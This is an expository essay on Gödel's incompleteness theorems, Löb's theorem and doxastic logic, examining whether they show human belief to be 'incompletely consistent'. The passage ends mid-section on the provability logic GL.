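# Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the consistency of human belief: what doxastic logic does and does not establish

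## The claim about the mind and the terms it uses

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. They concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them. Roughly, the first theorem states that any consistent formal system that includes some basic arithmetic can neither prove nor refute at least one sentence of its own language. The second states that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Neither theorem is about people, but philosophers, logicians and popular writers have applied both to the mind. One such claim is that Gödel showed the human mind to be "incompletely consistent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes applications in the philosophy of mind as "more controversial" than the theorems' influence on logic and the philosophy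 of mathematics.

The phrase "incompletely consistent" has no settled technical meaning. In standard logic a set of sentences is either consistent or it isn't, and "incomplete" is the name of a different property altogether. Someone who uses the phrase could have any of at least five things in mind:

1. People in fact hold beliefs that contradict each other.
2. A consistent mind cannot prove that it is consistent.
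3. A consistent mind cannot believe that it is consistent without ceasing to be so.
4. A mind cannot know that it is sane.
5. A mind is consistent only in part, or only in the long run.

### How the five readings differ

Whether people hold contradictory beliefs can be studied without Gödel. Grygiel, in *Towards the consistency of an inconsistent mind*, writes that the assumption of a non-contradictory mind seems no longer tenable. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, goes further and argues that some inconsistency is rational, because drawing on an inconsistent belief state is generally better than forcing the whole system to be consistent. If they are right, the theorems become less relevant to the mind, since both assume a consistent system. In classical logic, an inconsistent system proves every sentence of its language. It therefore also proves the sentence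 that states its own consistency, as the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* point out.

The claim about proof is closest to what Gödel showed. According to Fano and Graziani (2011), if the human mind were equivalent to some formal system K, the sentence expressing K's consistency would be true but unprovable in K. This limitation is mild, because people believe many things they cannot prove, and on this reading they could still believe in their own consistency.

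The claim that believing in one's own consistency would itself make one inconsistent is much stronger. The logician Raymond Smullyan proves a theorem of this kind in *Forever Undecided* (1987). It holds for a reasoner with unlimited logical powers who also accepts one odd sentence about his own beliefs. Whether it holds for anyone else depends on how much of that description fits them.

No theorem of logic uses the word "sanity", and a person can be deluded while holding perfectly consistent beliefs. Popular statements about self-trust usually connect logic to sanity by analogy. For instance, a summary of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* (2008) offers Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's second, as an explanation "by analogy".

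Partial consistency could mean that someone's beliefs about work are consistent with each other, as are their beliefs about their family, but the two sets contradict each other. It could also mean that contradictions arise but are temporary because the person resolves them. A third possibility is that the person is only partly confident in their own consistency, which may well be complete. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) discusses logics that can justify some of their own consistency. It asks how human beings "muster the physical drive to think" if conventional logics cannot establish their own consistency. It suggests, in an answer it calls imperfect, that a thinking being might have an approximate and partial "instinctive faith" in its own consistency, and that certain unusual formal systems model this faith.

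### The terms

A *formal system* is a language with axioms and rules whose proofs a machine could check. A simple example has two basic sentences, "it is raining" and "the street is wet", and compounds built from them with "not", "and" and "if ... then". Its axioms are "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet". Its rules are those of ordinary propositional logic, one of which permits the step from X and "if X then Y" to Y. "The street is wet" then has a three-line proof, which someone could check by comparing the shapes of the words without understanding them. Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can still decide whether a given sentence is one of them.

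A system or a set of beliefs is *consistent* when no contradiction follows from it. The rain system is consistent. If one adds the axiom "the street is not wet", it becomes inconsistent, although no two of its three axioms contradict each other and the trouble appears only when all three come together. Because a contradiction in classical logic yields every sentence, three definitions of consistency amount to the same thing:

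- the system never proves both a sentence and its negation;
- it does not prove ⊥, a fixed falsehood such as "0 is not equal to 0";
- there is at least one sentence that it does not prove.

A system is *sound* when everything it proves is true. A sound system is always consistent, since a sentence and its negation are never both true, but a consistent system can be unsound. The rain system, for example, is consistent in any weather but sound only on a wet day. The corresponding word for a believer is *accurate*, which means having no false beliefs. Popular accounts often confuse soundness with consistency. Mind Matters (2020), for example, explains "consistent" as proving only true statements, which is the definition of soundness. The difference matters for claims about the mind because, if one false belief were enough to make a person inconsistent, everybody would be inconsistent, and no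 theorem would be needed to show it.

A system is *complete* when, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. The rain system is complete because its axioms settle both basic sentences, and therefore every compound of them. If we add "the shop is open" to the language without changing the axioms, the system becomes incomplete. Smullyan likewise calls a reasoner's belief system incomplete if there is some proposition for which the reasoner will never believe either the proposition or its negation.

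This makes "incompletely consistent" an odd pairing. In classical logic, incompleteness rules out inconsistency, although it sounds like a milder form of it. An incomplete system fails to prove some sentence, which is enough to make it consistent by the last of the three definitions above. Inconsistent systems are all trivially complete because they prove every sentence.

Now suppose that a traveller believes three things about Australia:

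- Sydney is the capital of Australia.
- The capital of Australia lies on the coast.
- Sydney lies on the coast.

The capital is Canberra, which lies inland, so the first two beliefs are false, but the set is consistent. If the Australian parliament had chosen Sydney, all three sentences would be true, and sentences that could all be true together cannot yield a contradiction. The set is also incomplete, since nothing in it settles whether Sydney has more inhabitants than Melbourne. If the traveller now reads in a guidebook that Sydney is not the capital, and believes it without giving up the old belief, this true belief makes the set inconsistent.

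In doxastic logic, the logic of belief, *belief* is a relation between a reasoner and a proposition, and Bp means that the reasoner believes p. Bp can be true when p is false, as when the traveller believes that Sydney is Australia's capital. *Knowledge* is stricter, because Kp, which means that the reasoner knows p, implies that p is true. The traveller may know that Sydney is on the coast, having swum there, but cannot know that it is the capital, because that is false.

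Smullyan's Bp means that the reasoner believes p at some time, now or later, and Smullyan calls a reasoner consistent only if all the beliefs the reasoner ever holds, past and future, form a consistent set. By that standard, a traveller who drops the belief about Sydney on reading the guidebook is inconsistent for having believed first one thing and then its negation, though we would ordinarily call this learning. Results about Smullyan's consistent reasoners therefore apply only to reasoners who never have to retract a belief.

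*Closure* is the assumption that reasoners believe everything that follows logically from what they believe. A traveller would violate it by accepting the first two sentences about Australia but never putting them together, and so having no view on whether Sydney lies on the coast. Smullyan's simplest kind of reasoner satisfies closure by definition. He believes every tautology (every sentence true by its logical form alone), and whenever he believes X and "if X then Y", he sooner or later believes Y. Smullyan acknowledges that such a reasoner would have to be something like immortal, because there are infinitely many tautologies, but he does not consider this a problem in mathematics.

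### From the theorem to the mind

With these terms in place, one can write out the inference from Gödel's second theorem to the mind, which usually goes by in a single sentence. It needs at least five premises:

1. The mind's beliefs form a formal system that includes basic arithmetic.
2. These beliefs are closed under logical consequence.
3. The system can refer to its own beliefs.
4. "I am consistent" is the sentence that the second theorem is about.
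5. What the system cannot prove, the mind can neither believe nor know.

The conclusion is that a mind, if it is consistent, can neither believe nor know that it is. This result assumes the mind's consistency and does not establish it. In the best-known argument of this family, the philosopher J. R. Lucas used the first theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, some of the objections to his argument concern whether human minds are consistent, or whether anyone could establish that they are.

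It is a large assumption that the mind's beliefs form a formal system, and Gödel needed a version of it when he applied his theorem to people. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) separates two parts of what he assumed. The first, which the paper names the Infallibility Hypothesis, is that human logical reasoning is infallible when people are actively making decisions. The second is that this reasoning proceeds solely through a formal system with true axioms and truth-preserving rules. Nearly all mathematicians accept that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but this is a different claim from saying that the people who do arithmetic are consistent.

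*Languages with Self Reference II* observes that one can read a formal theory of an agent's beliefs either as the agent's own conclusions or as the theory of someone else who is reasoning about the agent. The inference needs the first reading. A psychologist could write a consistent theory of a patient's muddled beliefs, and if Gödel's theorem applied to anything in that case, it would apply to the psychologist's theory.

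The argument needs less closure than one would expect, which matters because closure looks like the premise that real people most obviously fail. In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz supposes that a computer could list all the mathematical sentences a person believes, and considers the larger set of everything that follows from them in Peano arithmetic. If this larger set is consistent, the second theorem applies to it, so it does not contain the arithmetical sentence stating that "0 = 1" does not follow from the person's beliefs. The beliefs are part of the larger set, so they don't contain that sentence either. The person therefore need not believe everything that follows from his or her beliefs. Schwarz also sketches a proof that the argument can do without the computer's list if the person has positive introspection, meaning that whoever believes something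 also believes that he or she believes it.

Schwarz's argument rules out belief in a particular sentence of arithmetic. Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers, and the theorem is about a sentence of this numerical kind. A commenter on Schwarz's essay objected that "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" is not a mathematical proposition. Someone whose only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0 could also believe, in plain words, that their mathematical beliefs are consistent. This person would believe nothing about code numbers, and there would be no contradiction. Schwarz granted that the argument has a gap here, though he still suspects a real paradox behind it. The objection seems to show at least that anyone who wants to move from the arithmetical sentence to the ordinary thought has to argue that believing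 the one commits a person to believing the other.

The proof also requires a sentence p such that the reasoner believes "p is true if and only if I never believe p". This is a stronger assumption than that people can talk about their own beliefs, which they do all the time. A person can decline to believe this equivalence, and Smullyan recommends doing so to anyone who wants to keep believing in their own consistency. In the formal systems that Gödel studied, the corresponding equivalence is a theorem, so it cannot be rejected in the same way.

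The step from "cannot prove" to "cannot believe or know" has the least support in the theorems. Provability is relative to a system, and a sentence with no proof in one system has a proof in another, if only because one can add it as an axiom. The second theorem leaves open whether mathematicians can show by a conclusive argument that a given system is consistent, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can for many systems. Smullyan quotes a popularizer who confused what arithmetic proves with what people know, writing that by Gödel's theorem "we can never know that Arithmetic is consistent", and calls this claim "sheer nonsense".

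Smullyan's own argument does not assume that the mind is a formal system or that it believes only what it can prove. Gödel used the letter B for "provable", from the German *beweisbar*. Smullyan reads the same letter as "believes", a coincidence he calls fortunate, and repeats the proof for reasoners. His argument does require that the reasoner's beliefs be closed, that the reasoner be aware of this and of having those beliefs, and that the reasoner have accepted the odd sentence about never believing p.

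## What Gödel's two theorems prove

Smullyan could repeat Gödel's proof for reasoners because the proof relies on rather little. In its original setting it is about a formal system F, and the first incompleteness theorem makes three assumptions about F:

- A machine could decide whether any given sentence is an axiom of F. A machine could then also list the theorems of F one after another.
- F contains some arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, is enough.
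- F is consistent.

The first theorem states that the language of F then contains a sentence that F neither proves nor refutes, where refuting a sentence means proving its negation. The second theorem needs slightly more arithmetic, including some mathematical induction. It states that F does not prove the sentence expressing F's consistency. Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, contain enough arithmetic for both theorems.

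The theorem needs each of these assumptions. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is consistent and complete, so the theorem implies that no machine could list it. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, and so is Euclidean geometry (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Inconsistent systems are trivially complete.

Some incomplete systems can be completed by adding an axiom. For example, if deleting an axiom made a complete system incomplete, putting it back makes the system complete again. Adding the undecided sentence as an axiom does not complete the systems in Gödel's first theorem. If the enlarged system is consistent, it still satisfies the theorem's assumptions, so it has an undecided sentence of its own.

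In *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931), Gödel worked with one particular system, which combined axioms for the whole numbers with the logic of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. His proof of half of the first theorem assumed ω-consistency, which is stronger than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough.

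### Sentences as numbers

The language of arithmetic has expressions for numbers but none for sentences or proofs. Gödel therefore gave every sentence a number. He first numbered each basic symbol. A string of symbols with the numbers a, b, c and so on then gets the number 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ × …, with the primes in order as bases. If "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 5, the sentence "0 = 0" gets 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2,430. Every number factors into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the sentence from 2,430. A proof is a sequence of sentences, and applying the same method to the numbers of those sentences gives the proof a number too.

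Because a machine can check proofs, "m is the code of a proof of the sentence with code n" is a computable relation between two numbers, much like "m is divisible by n". When particular numbers are substituted for m and n in such a relation, a system F with enough arithmetic proves the resulting statement if it is true and its negation if it is false.

A sentence is provable when some number codes a proof of it. Let □A be the sentence of F stating that A is provable. If A is provable, F also proves □A, because the code of the proof is an example of such a number. If A is not provable, F proves for each individual number that it does not code a proof of A, but F may still not prove the general statement ¬□A.

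The proof also needs the *diagonal lemma*. For any property of numbers that the language can express, there is a sentence D such that F proves "D if and only if the code of D has the property". Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* constructs D using nothing more than the substitution of a number into a formula:

1. Let B(x) be the formula "putting the number x into the formula with code x gives a sentence whose code has the property".
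2. B(x) is a formula, so it has a code. Call this code k.
3. Let D be B(k), the sentence that results from putting k into B(x).
4. D then states that putting k into the formula with code k gives a sentence whose code has the property. But the formula with code k is B(x), and putting k into it gives D.

F contains enough arithmetic to carry out the computation in step 4, so it proves the equivalence.

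Gödel denied that this construction is circular. The sentence describes a formula by a recipe, and it turns out only afterwards, "in some way by accident", that the recipe produces that very sentence. The lemma guarantees only that D and the statement about D's code have the same truth value. F proves this equivalence, but the proof does not make the two synonymous, so the lemma does not establish that D says something about itself, as logicians often describe it.

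### Why the Gödel sentence is undecided

Applying the diagonal lemma to the property of not being the code of a provable sentence gives the Gödel sentence G, for which F proves G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose F proved G. The proof would have a code, so F would prove □G. But F also proves G → ¬□G, so it would also prove ¬□G and be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G.

Now suppose that F proved ¬G. By the equivalence, F would also prove □G, which states that some number codes a proof of G. But if F is consistent, G has no proof in F, and F proves separately for each number 0, 1, 2, and so on that it does not code one.

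This would be very odd, but not a contradiction in the ordinary sense. A proof is finite, so it can use only finitely many of the individual denials, which always leaves infinitely many numbers that it hasn't ruled out. A system is *ω-consistent* if this odd situation never arises for any formula. *The joint provability logic of consistency and ω-consistency* (Boolos, 2010) states that every ω-consistent system is consistent but the converse fails. *On Gödel's “Much Weaker” Assumption* (2022) notes that all sound systems are ω-consistent, so anyone who accepts that the axioms of F are true must also accept Gödel's extra assumption.

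Rosser avoided the assumption by using a different sentence, R, which is provably equivalent to "for every proof of R there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code".

- Suppose F proves R, and the proof has code n. If F is consistent, no number below n codes a proof of ¬R, and F can prove this by going through the finitely many cases. It follows that R has a proof with no smaller-coded proof of ¬R, which contradicts R. So F proves ¬R too.
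- Suppose F proves ¬R, and the proof has code n. If F is consistent, no number up to n codes a proof of R, and again F can prove this case by case. Any proof of R would then have a code larger than n, and n already codes a proof of ¬R. That is what R states, so F proves R too.

If F proved either Rosser's sentence or its negation, F would be inconsistent. Showing this requires checking only the numbers up to n, where n is the code of the supposed proof, whereas Gödel's argument ran into difficulty because it involved infinitely many numbers.

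If F is consistent, G is also true, because G is equivalent to the statement that no number codes a proof of G, and no number does. This is why people call G "true but unprovable". But the argument for G's truth assumes that F is consistent, so someone who has no view about F's consistency has no reason yet to accept G.

### The second theorem

The first half of that proof established that if F is consistent, then F does not prove G. Gödel observed that this elementary reasoning can be carried out inside F. Let ⊥ be the sentence "0 = 1", and let Con(F) be ¬□⊥, the statement that F does not prove 0 = 1. F then proves Con(F) → ¬□G. If F also proved Con(F), it would prove ¬□G and therefore G. Since a consistent F does not prove G, it does not prove Con(F) either.

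Gödel only outlined this argument, and the sequel in which he intended to give the details never appeared. The first detailed proof is in a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. The logician M. H. Löb later reduced what the proof requires of the provability predicate to three *derivability conditions*:

- **D1.** If F proves A, then F proves □A.
- **D2.** F proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
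- **D3.** F proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because an actual proof of A has a code that F can verify. D2 holds because a proof of A → B, followed by a proof of A and then the line B, is a proof of B, and F contains enough arithmetic to prove this in general. D3 is harder to establish because it requires F itself to prove, for each sentence A, that D1 holds. For PA, the verification takes about a dozen tedious pages, according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*.

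The second theorem now follows by simple steps. F proves each of these sentences:

1. G → ¬□G (from the diagonal lemma)
2. G → (□G → ⊥) (line 1 rewritten, since "not X" is equivalent to "if X, then ⊥")
3. □(G → (□G → ⊥)) (line 2, by D1)
4. □G → □(□G → ⊥) (line 3, by D2)
5. □G → (□□G → □⊥) (line 4, by D2)
6. □G → □□G (D3)
7. □G → □⊥ (lines 5 and 6)
8. ¬□⊥ → ¬□G (line 7)

Line 8 is the first half of the first theorem, now as a theorem of F. Suppose that F also proves its own consistency. It then proves four more sentences:

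9. ¬□⊥ (the supposition)
10. ¬□G (lines 8 and 9)
11. G (line 10, by the other direction of the diagonal lemma)
12. □G (line 11, by D1)

Lines 10 and 12 contradict each other. So if F proves its own consistency, F is inconsistent.

G and Con(F) are equivalent in F, so the Gödel sentence amounts to a natural claim about the system, that it is consistent. Lines 8 and 11 give Con(F) → G. For the converse, ⊥ → G is a tautology, so D1 and D2 yield □⊥ → □G. If G holds, then □G fails, so □⊥ fails too, which is Con(F).

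The derivation would work for any □ that satisfies the diagonal lemma and the three conditions, whether or not it stands for provability. *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives an example. If □A means "A is a sentence", all three conditions hold in PA. The second theorem then states that PA, if consistent, cannot prove the false statement that "0 = 1" is not a sentence. So the conditions fall far short of defining provability. A predicate for belief might also satisfy them, and Smullyan's argument about reasoners concerns a believer for whom they hold.

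Whether the theorem applies also depends on how a sentence expresses consistency. In Rosser's sense, a sentence is provable if it has a proof and no proof of its negation has a smaller code. For a consistent system, exactly the same sentences are provable in this sense as in the ordinary one. Yet F can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense. There is a proof of "0 is not equal to 1", with some code n, and F can check that no number up to n codes a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 would therefore have a larger code than a proof of its negation, so it would not count. This does not rule out an ordinary proof of 0 = 1, so most people would hesitate to call it a proof of consistency.

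Cheng (2020), in *On the Depth of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, mentions that PA proves the consistency of every finite part of itself. Any contradiction in PA would use only finitely many axioms, so it would have to come from one of the parts that PA proves consistent. But PA does not prove the single statement that covers all these parts at once. Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, argues that the consistency of PA is equivalent to a series of statements, and that the usual formula Con(PA) is stronger than this series. If he is right, the second incompleteness theorem shows that PA cannot prove Con(PA), but concluding that PA cannot prove its own consistency takes a further argument.

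### Löb's theorem

The sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. Is H provable? Nothing obvious settles the matter. If H is provable it is true, and if it is unprovable it is false, and both seem possible. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a problem of Leon Henkin*, answered the question, and a more general theorem came out of it:

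**Löb's theorem.** If F proves □A → A, then F proves A.

By Löb's theorem, F proves the hypothesis "if A is provable, then A" only if F proves A. This is surprising, because the hypothesis states only that F is reliable about A, which one would expect a decent system to prove for every A. Under the theorem, for example, PA proves "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" only if PA proves the conjecture itself. In that case the statement is trivial, because anything implies a sentence that PA already proves.

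The proof resembles a joke argument known as Curry's paradox, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* illustrates with Santa Claus. Take a sentence S that reads "Santa Claus is real if S is true". Suppose for a moment that S is true. Then what it states holds, and together with our supposition this makes Santa Claus real. So he is real if S is true. But that is exactly what S states, which means that S is true and Santa Claus is real. Arithmetic cannot express "true" for its own sentences, which blocks the joke, but it can express "provable". The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S for which F proves S ↔ (□S → A). Suppose that F proves □A → A. Then F proves each of the following:

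1. S → (□S → A) (from the diagonal lemma)
2. □(S → (□S → A)) (line 1, by D1)
3. □S → □(□S → A) (line 2, by D2)
4. □S → (□□S → □A) (line 3, by D2)
5. □S → □□S (D3)
6. □S → □A (lines 4 and 5)
7. □A → A (the supposition)
8. □S → A (lines 6 and 7)
9. S (line 8, by the other direction of the diagonal lemma)
10. □S (line 9, by D1)
11. A (lines 8 and 10)

Henkin's sentence H is therefore provable, since F proves □H → H. According to *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), discussion of Henkin's question led to provability logic, whose standard system is GL.

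The second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which A is "0 = 1". In propositional logic, "0 = 1 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". A system that proves its own consistency therefore proves □⊥ → ⊥, where ⊥ stands for 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem it then proves ⊥, so it is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem extends the second theorem's limit on self-trust beyond consistency. A system can prove "if I prove this sentence, then it is true" only for sentences that it already proves.

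### What does not follow

Adding Con(PA) to PA as an axiom gives a system that proves Con(PA) but not its own consistency. One can add the new system's consistency as another axiom and repeat this indefinitely. ZFC proves Con(PA) without adding it as an axiom, and in 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved it using a principle that PA cannot prove.

The theorem is most damaging to Hilbert's project of proving the consistency of powerful systems, such as set theory, within a much weaker theory that treats proofs as finite strings of symbols. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so no theory contained in ZFC can prove ZFC's consistency either. Gödel nevertheless wrote in 1931 that his result did not contradict Hilbert's standpoint, because there might be finite methods of proof that the system in his paper could not express.

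The popular conclusion that nobody can ever know arithmetic to be consistent goes much further than Gödel's second theorem. In *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan blames such misunderstandings partly on irresponsible science reporters and other popularizers. He also repeats the mathematician André Weil's quip that God exists because arithmetic is consistent and the Devil exists because we cannot prove it. Smullyan finds the joke delightful but misleading, because we can prove that arithmetic is consistent even though arithmetic itself cannot. He argues that every theorem of arithmetic is true and that true sentences never contradict each other.

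In his rebuttal, Smullyan then supposes that arithmetic did prove its own consistency. The proof would give us no reason to trust arithmetic, because an inconsistent arithmetic would prove its own consistency too. Relying on it would be as foolish as believing that a man is honest because he says so. We therefore lose nothing by not having such a proof, and Smullyan concludes that the theorem "doesn't cast the faintest ray of doubt" on arithmetic.

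For a system F that satisfies the derivability conditions, the second theorem shows how to turn a proof of Con(F) within F into a proof of a contradiction. A mathematician who found a proof of Con(PA) within PA would therefore have discovered that PA is inconsistent.

Smullyan's positive argument is weaker than his rebuttal. It assumes that every theorem of arithmetic is true, which is a stronger claim than the consistency it is supposed to establish. Someone who doubted the induction axioms would not accept that premise. A proof in ZFC would not be much help either, because ZFC contains all of arithmetic under translation and much more that one could doubt. So the second theorem does rule out convincing such a sceptic by means weaker than arithmetic. But this is not evidence that the sceptic is right, and it changes very little for people who already have good reasons to accept the axioms.

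### A consistent system that proves its own inconsistency

A system's proof of its own consistency is worthless as evidence, and a proof of its own inconsistency is not decisive either. For example, let N be PA plus the axiom ¬Con(PA), which states that PA is inconsistent. Assume that PA is in fact consistent.

N is then consistent too. If N proved a contradiction, PA alone would prove that ¬Con(PA) leads to a contradiction, and would therefore prove Con(PA), which the second theorem rules out.

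N nevertheless proves that N is inconsistent. Its extra axiom is that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. Every axiom of PA is also an axiom of N, so such a proof would also be a proof in N, and N can prove this. N therefore proves ¬Con(N), although there is no proof of 0 = 1 in N. Gödel remarked in a parenthesis near the end of his paper that some consistent systems prove the statement of their own inconsistency.

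N can prove that a proof of 0 = 1 exists and still be consistent because it is not ω-consistent. It proves that some number codes such a proof, and it also proves that 0 does not, that 1 does not, and so on for every ordinary number. No finite part of this is contradictory. Since N is consistent, there are mathematical structures in which all its axioms hold. These structures, called non-standard models, contain extra elements that come after all the ordinary numbers. One of these elements satisfies the formula for coding a proof of 0 = 1, but it cannot be decoded into a finite list of sentences.

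N also shows why Rosser's improvement is useful. *Is PA + ~Con(PA) a complete theory?*, a message to a logicians' mailing list, considers whether N proves its own Gödel sentence, and notes that Gödel's version of the first theorem does not settle this because N is not ω-consistent. The equivalence of G and Con(F) does settle it. That equivalence requires only the derivability conditions, which N satisfies, so N proves that its Gödel sentence is equivalent to Con(N). N refutes Con(N), so it also refutes its Gödel sentence, even though that sentence is true. N is still incomplete, but showing this requires Rosser's sentence.

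Similarly, Smullyan notes that someone who believes himself to be inconsistent need not be inconsistent, but must have at least one false belief. If he is consistent, his belief that he is inconsistent is false. If he is inconsistent in Smullyan's sense, he believes ⊥, which is false.

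## How doxastic logic represents consistent belief

The proof of the second incompleteness theorem uses the three derivability conditions and the diagonal lemma. The standard logic of belief satisfies all three conditions when "provable" is replaced with "believed". Its believers are consistent and believe that they are, which leads to no contradiction because the logic has nothing corresponding to the diagonal lemma.

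The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out the approach behind this logic in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). On this approach, an agent's beliefs divide all the ways things could be, or *possible worlds*, into those compatible with the beliefs and those incompatible with them. The agent believes p if p is true in every compatible world. The formal models avoid circularity by first specifying which worlds are *accessible* from which. The accessible worlds serve as the compatible ones, and we use them to work out what the agent believes.

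### A model of one believer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains the models with an example about Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. In a variant of this example, Zoe hears clucking and wrongly concludes that there is a hen in the yard. The yard is empty, and the clucking comes from a recording that a neighbour is playing. She has no opinion about whether there is also a dog, because the local dog never barks.

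There are four possible worlds: one with a hen and a dog, one with only a hen, one with only a dog, and the actual world, where the yard is empty. Only the two worlds with a hen are accessible from the actual one, so Zoe believes that there is a hen. She believes neither that there is a dog nor that there is no dog, since only one of those two worlds has a dog.

What Zoe believes about her own beliefs also depends on her beliefs in the other worlds. Suppose she hears the same clucking in all four worlds, so that the same two hen worlds are accessible from each. Then she believes there is a hen in both accessible worlds, so in the actual world she believes that she believes there is a hen.

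### The axioms and what they require of a model

All models of this kind obey the axiom K and a rule called *necessitation*: if a sentence is a theorem of the logic, then so is the sentence stating that the agent believes it. Each of the other axioms corresponds to a condition on accessibility. (The axiom K is different from the operator K for knowledge, and the axiom D has no connection with the conditions D1 to D3.)

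| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Condition on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) | Whoever believes p and "if p, then q" also believes q | None |
| D | Bp → ¬B¬p | Nobody believes both p and its negation | From every world, at least one world is accessible |
| 4 | Bp → BBp | Whoever believes p believes that they believe it | Any world accessible in two steps is accessible in one |
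| 5 | ¬Bp → B¬Bp | Whoever does not believe p believes that they do not | Worlds accessible from the same world are accessible from each other and from themselves |
| T (for knowledge) | Kp → p | Whatever an agent knows is true | Every world is accessible from itself |

K and necessitation together amount to closure. Axiom 4 is positive introspection, and axiom 5 is negative introspection. Each condition on accessibility makes the corresponding axiom hold. For example, suppose Zoe does not believe that there is a dog because one world accessible to her has no dog. By the condition for axiom 5, that world is accessible from every world accessible to her. She therefore does not believe that there is a dog in any of those worlds, so she believes that she does not believe it.

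D is equivalent to ¬B⊥, which states that the agent does not believe a contradiction. An agent who believed both p and ¬p would, by closure, believe ⊥ and therefore every sentence. If an agent had no accessible worlds, ⊥ would be vacuously true in all of them, and the agent would believe it. D excludes this by requiring at least one accessible world.

The logic with axioms K, D, 4 and 5 is called KD45. Reichgelt (1989), in *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief*, reported a consensus on it as the logic of belief. Hintikka's own system was weaker, since he accepted positive introspection but not axiom 5. KD4 is the closest match, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

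Knowledge needs the axiom T because nobody can know something false. Zoe's beliefs violate T, since the yard is empty in the actual world and that world is not accessible from itself. For accessibility to represent knowledge, the actual world must always be accessible from itself, because true information cannot rule it out. T also makes D redundant, because if every world is accessible from itself, then each world has at least one world accessible from it. The consistency of what people know therefore follows from its truth, but beliefs can be false, so their consistency needs a separate axiom.

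### Doubts about introspection

Both introspection axioms are controversial. Páez, in *Moore's Paradox and the Logic of Belief*, objects to axiom 4 with the example of Mary, who believes that it is raining but does not believe that she believes it, since she may be thinking only about the weather. Páez replaces the axiom with Bp → ¬B¬Bp, which says that whoever believes p does not believe that they don't believe p. Mary can satisfy this axiom without having any belief about whether she believes it is raining.

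Negative introspection is more demanding, since it requires agents to notice everything they do not believe. Davis and Morgenstern (1983), in *Epistemic Logic and its Applications*, trace its plausibility to simple cases in which an agent can work out what does not follow from the available information. An agent can always do this in principle in propositional logic. Richer logics have no general method for showing that a conclusion does not follow, so an agent may be unable either to derive p or to show that p is underivable.

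Under axiom 5 for knowledge, agents who don't know something know that they don't know it. This is called negative introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Voorbraak (1993) with a result that shows how strong this assumption can be. If agents also have consistent beliefs and believe whatever they know, they can never wrongly believe that they know something. For example, suppose a traveller believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and that he knows this. He doesn't know it, because it is false. By negative introspection, he knows that he doesn't know it, and therefore believes that he doesn't. He then believes both that he knows it and that he doesn't, so his beliefs are inconsistent.

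The axiom turns an ordinary case of overconfidence into a contradiction. It seems far more reasonable to conclude that the axiom is too strong for people than that everyone who overestimates their knowledge is inconsistent.

### Believing in one's own consistency

In KD45 it takes two lines to prove that agents believe in their own consistency:

1. ¬B⊥ (D)
2. B¬B⊥ (line 1, by necessitation)

Line 1 states that the agent is consistent, and line 2 states that the agent believes this. The belief does not lead to an inconsistency. A model with a single world, accessible from itself, satisfies all the axioms of KD45, and no contradiction is true in that model, so the logic cannot prove one.

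KD45 agents believe they are consistent because of the necessitation rule, not because they examine themselves. Under this rule, agents believe every theorem of the logic, including the theorems that describe them. With D as an axiom, their consistency is one of those theorems, so they believe it.

They even believe in their own accuracy. For every sentence p, a KD45 agent believes "if I believe p, then p is true":

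- Suppose the agent believes p. Whatever follows from p is then also among the agent's beliefs, and "if I believe p, then p is true" follows from p.
- Suppose the agent does not believe p. By axiom 5 the agent believes "I do not believe p", and the conditional follows from that as well, because its first half is false.

Zoe therefore believes that if she believes there is a hen in the yard, then there is one. This belief is false because the yard is empty even though she believes there is a hen in it. By Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove the corresponding statement, "if p is provable in this system, then p is true", only when it also proves p.

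### The logic of provability

The modal logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, has the same language with a box for "it is provable that". It keeps K and necessitation, and adds a formal version of Löb's theorem as an axiom:

□(□A → A) → □A

Axiom 4 follows from this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that the theorems of GL are exactly the formulas that Peano arithmetic proves under every translation of their letters into arithmetical sentences.

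Adding D to GL produces a contradiction:

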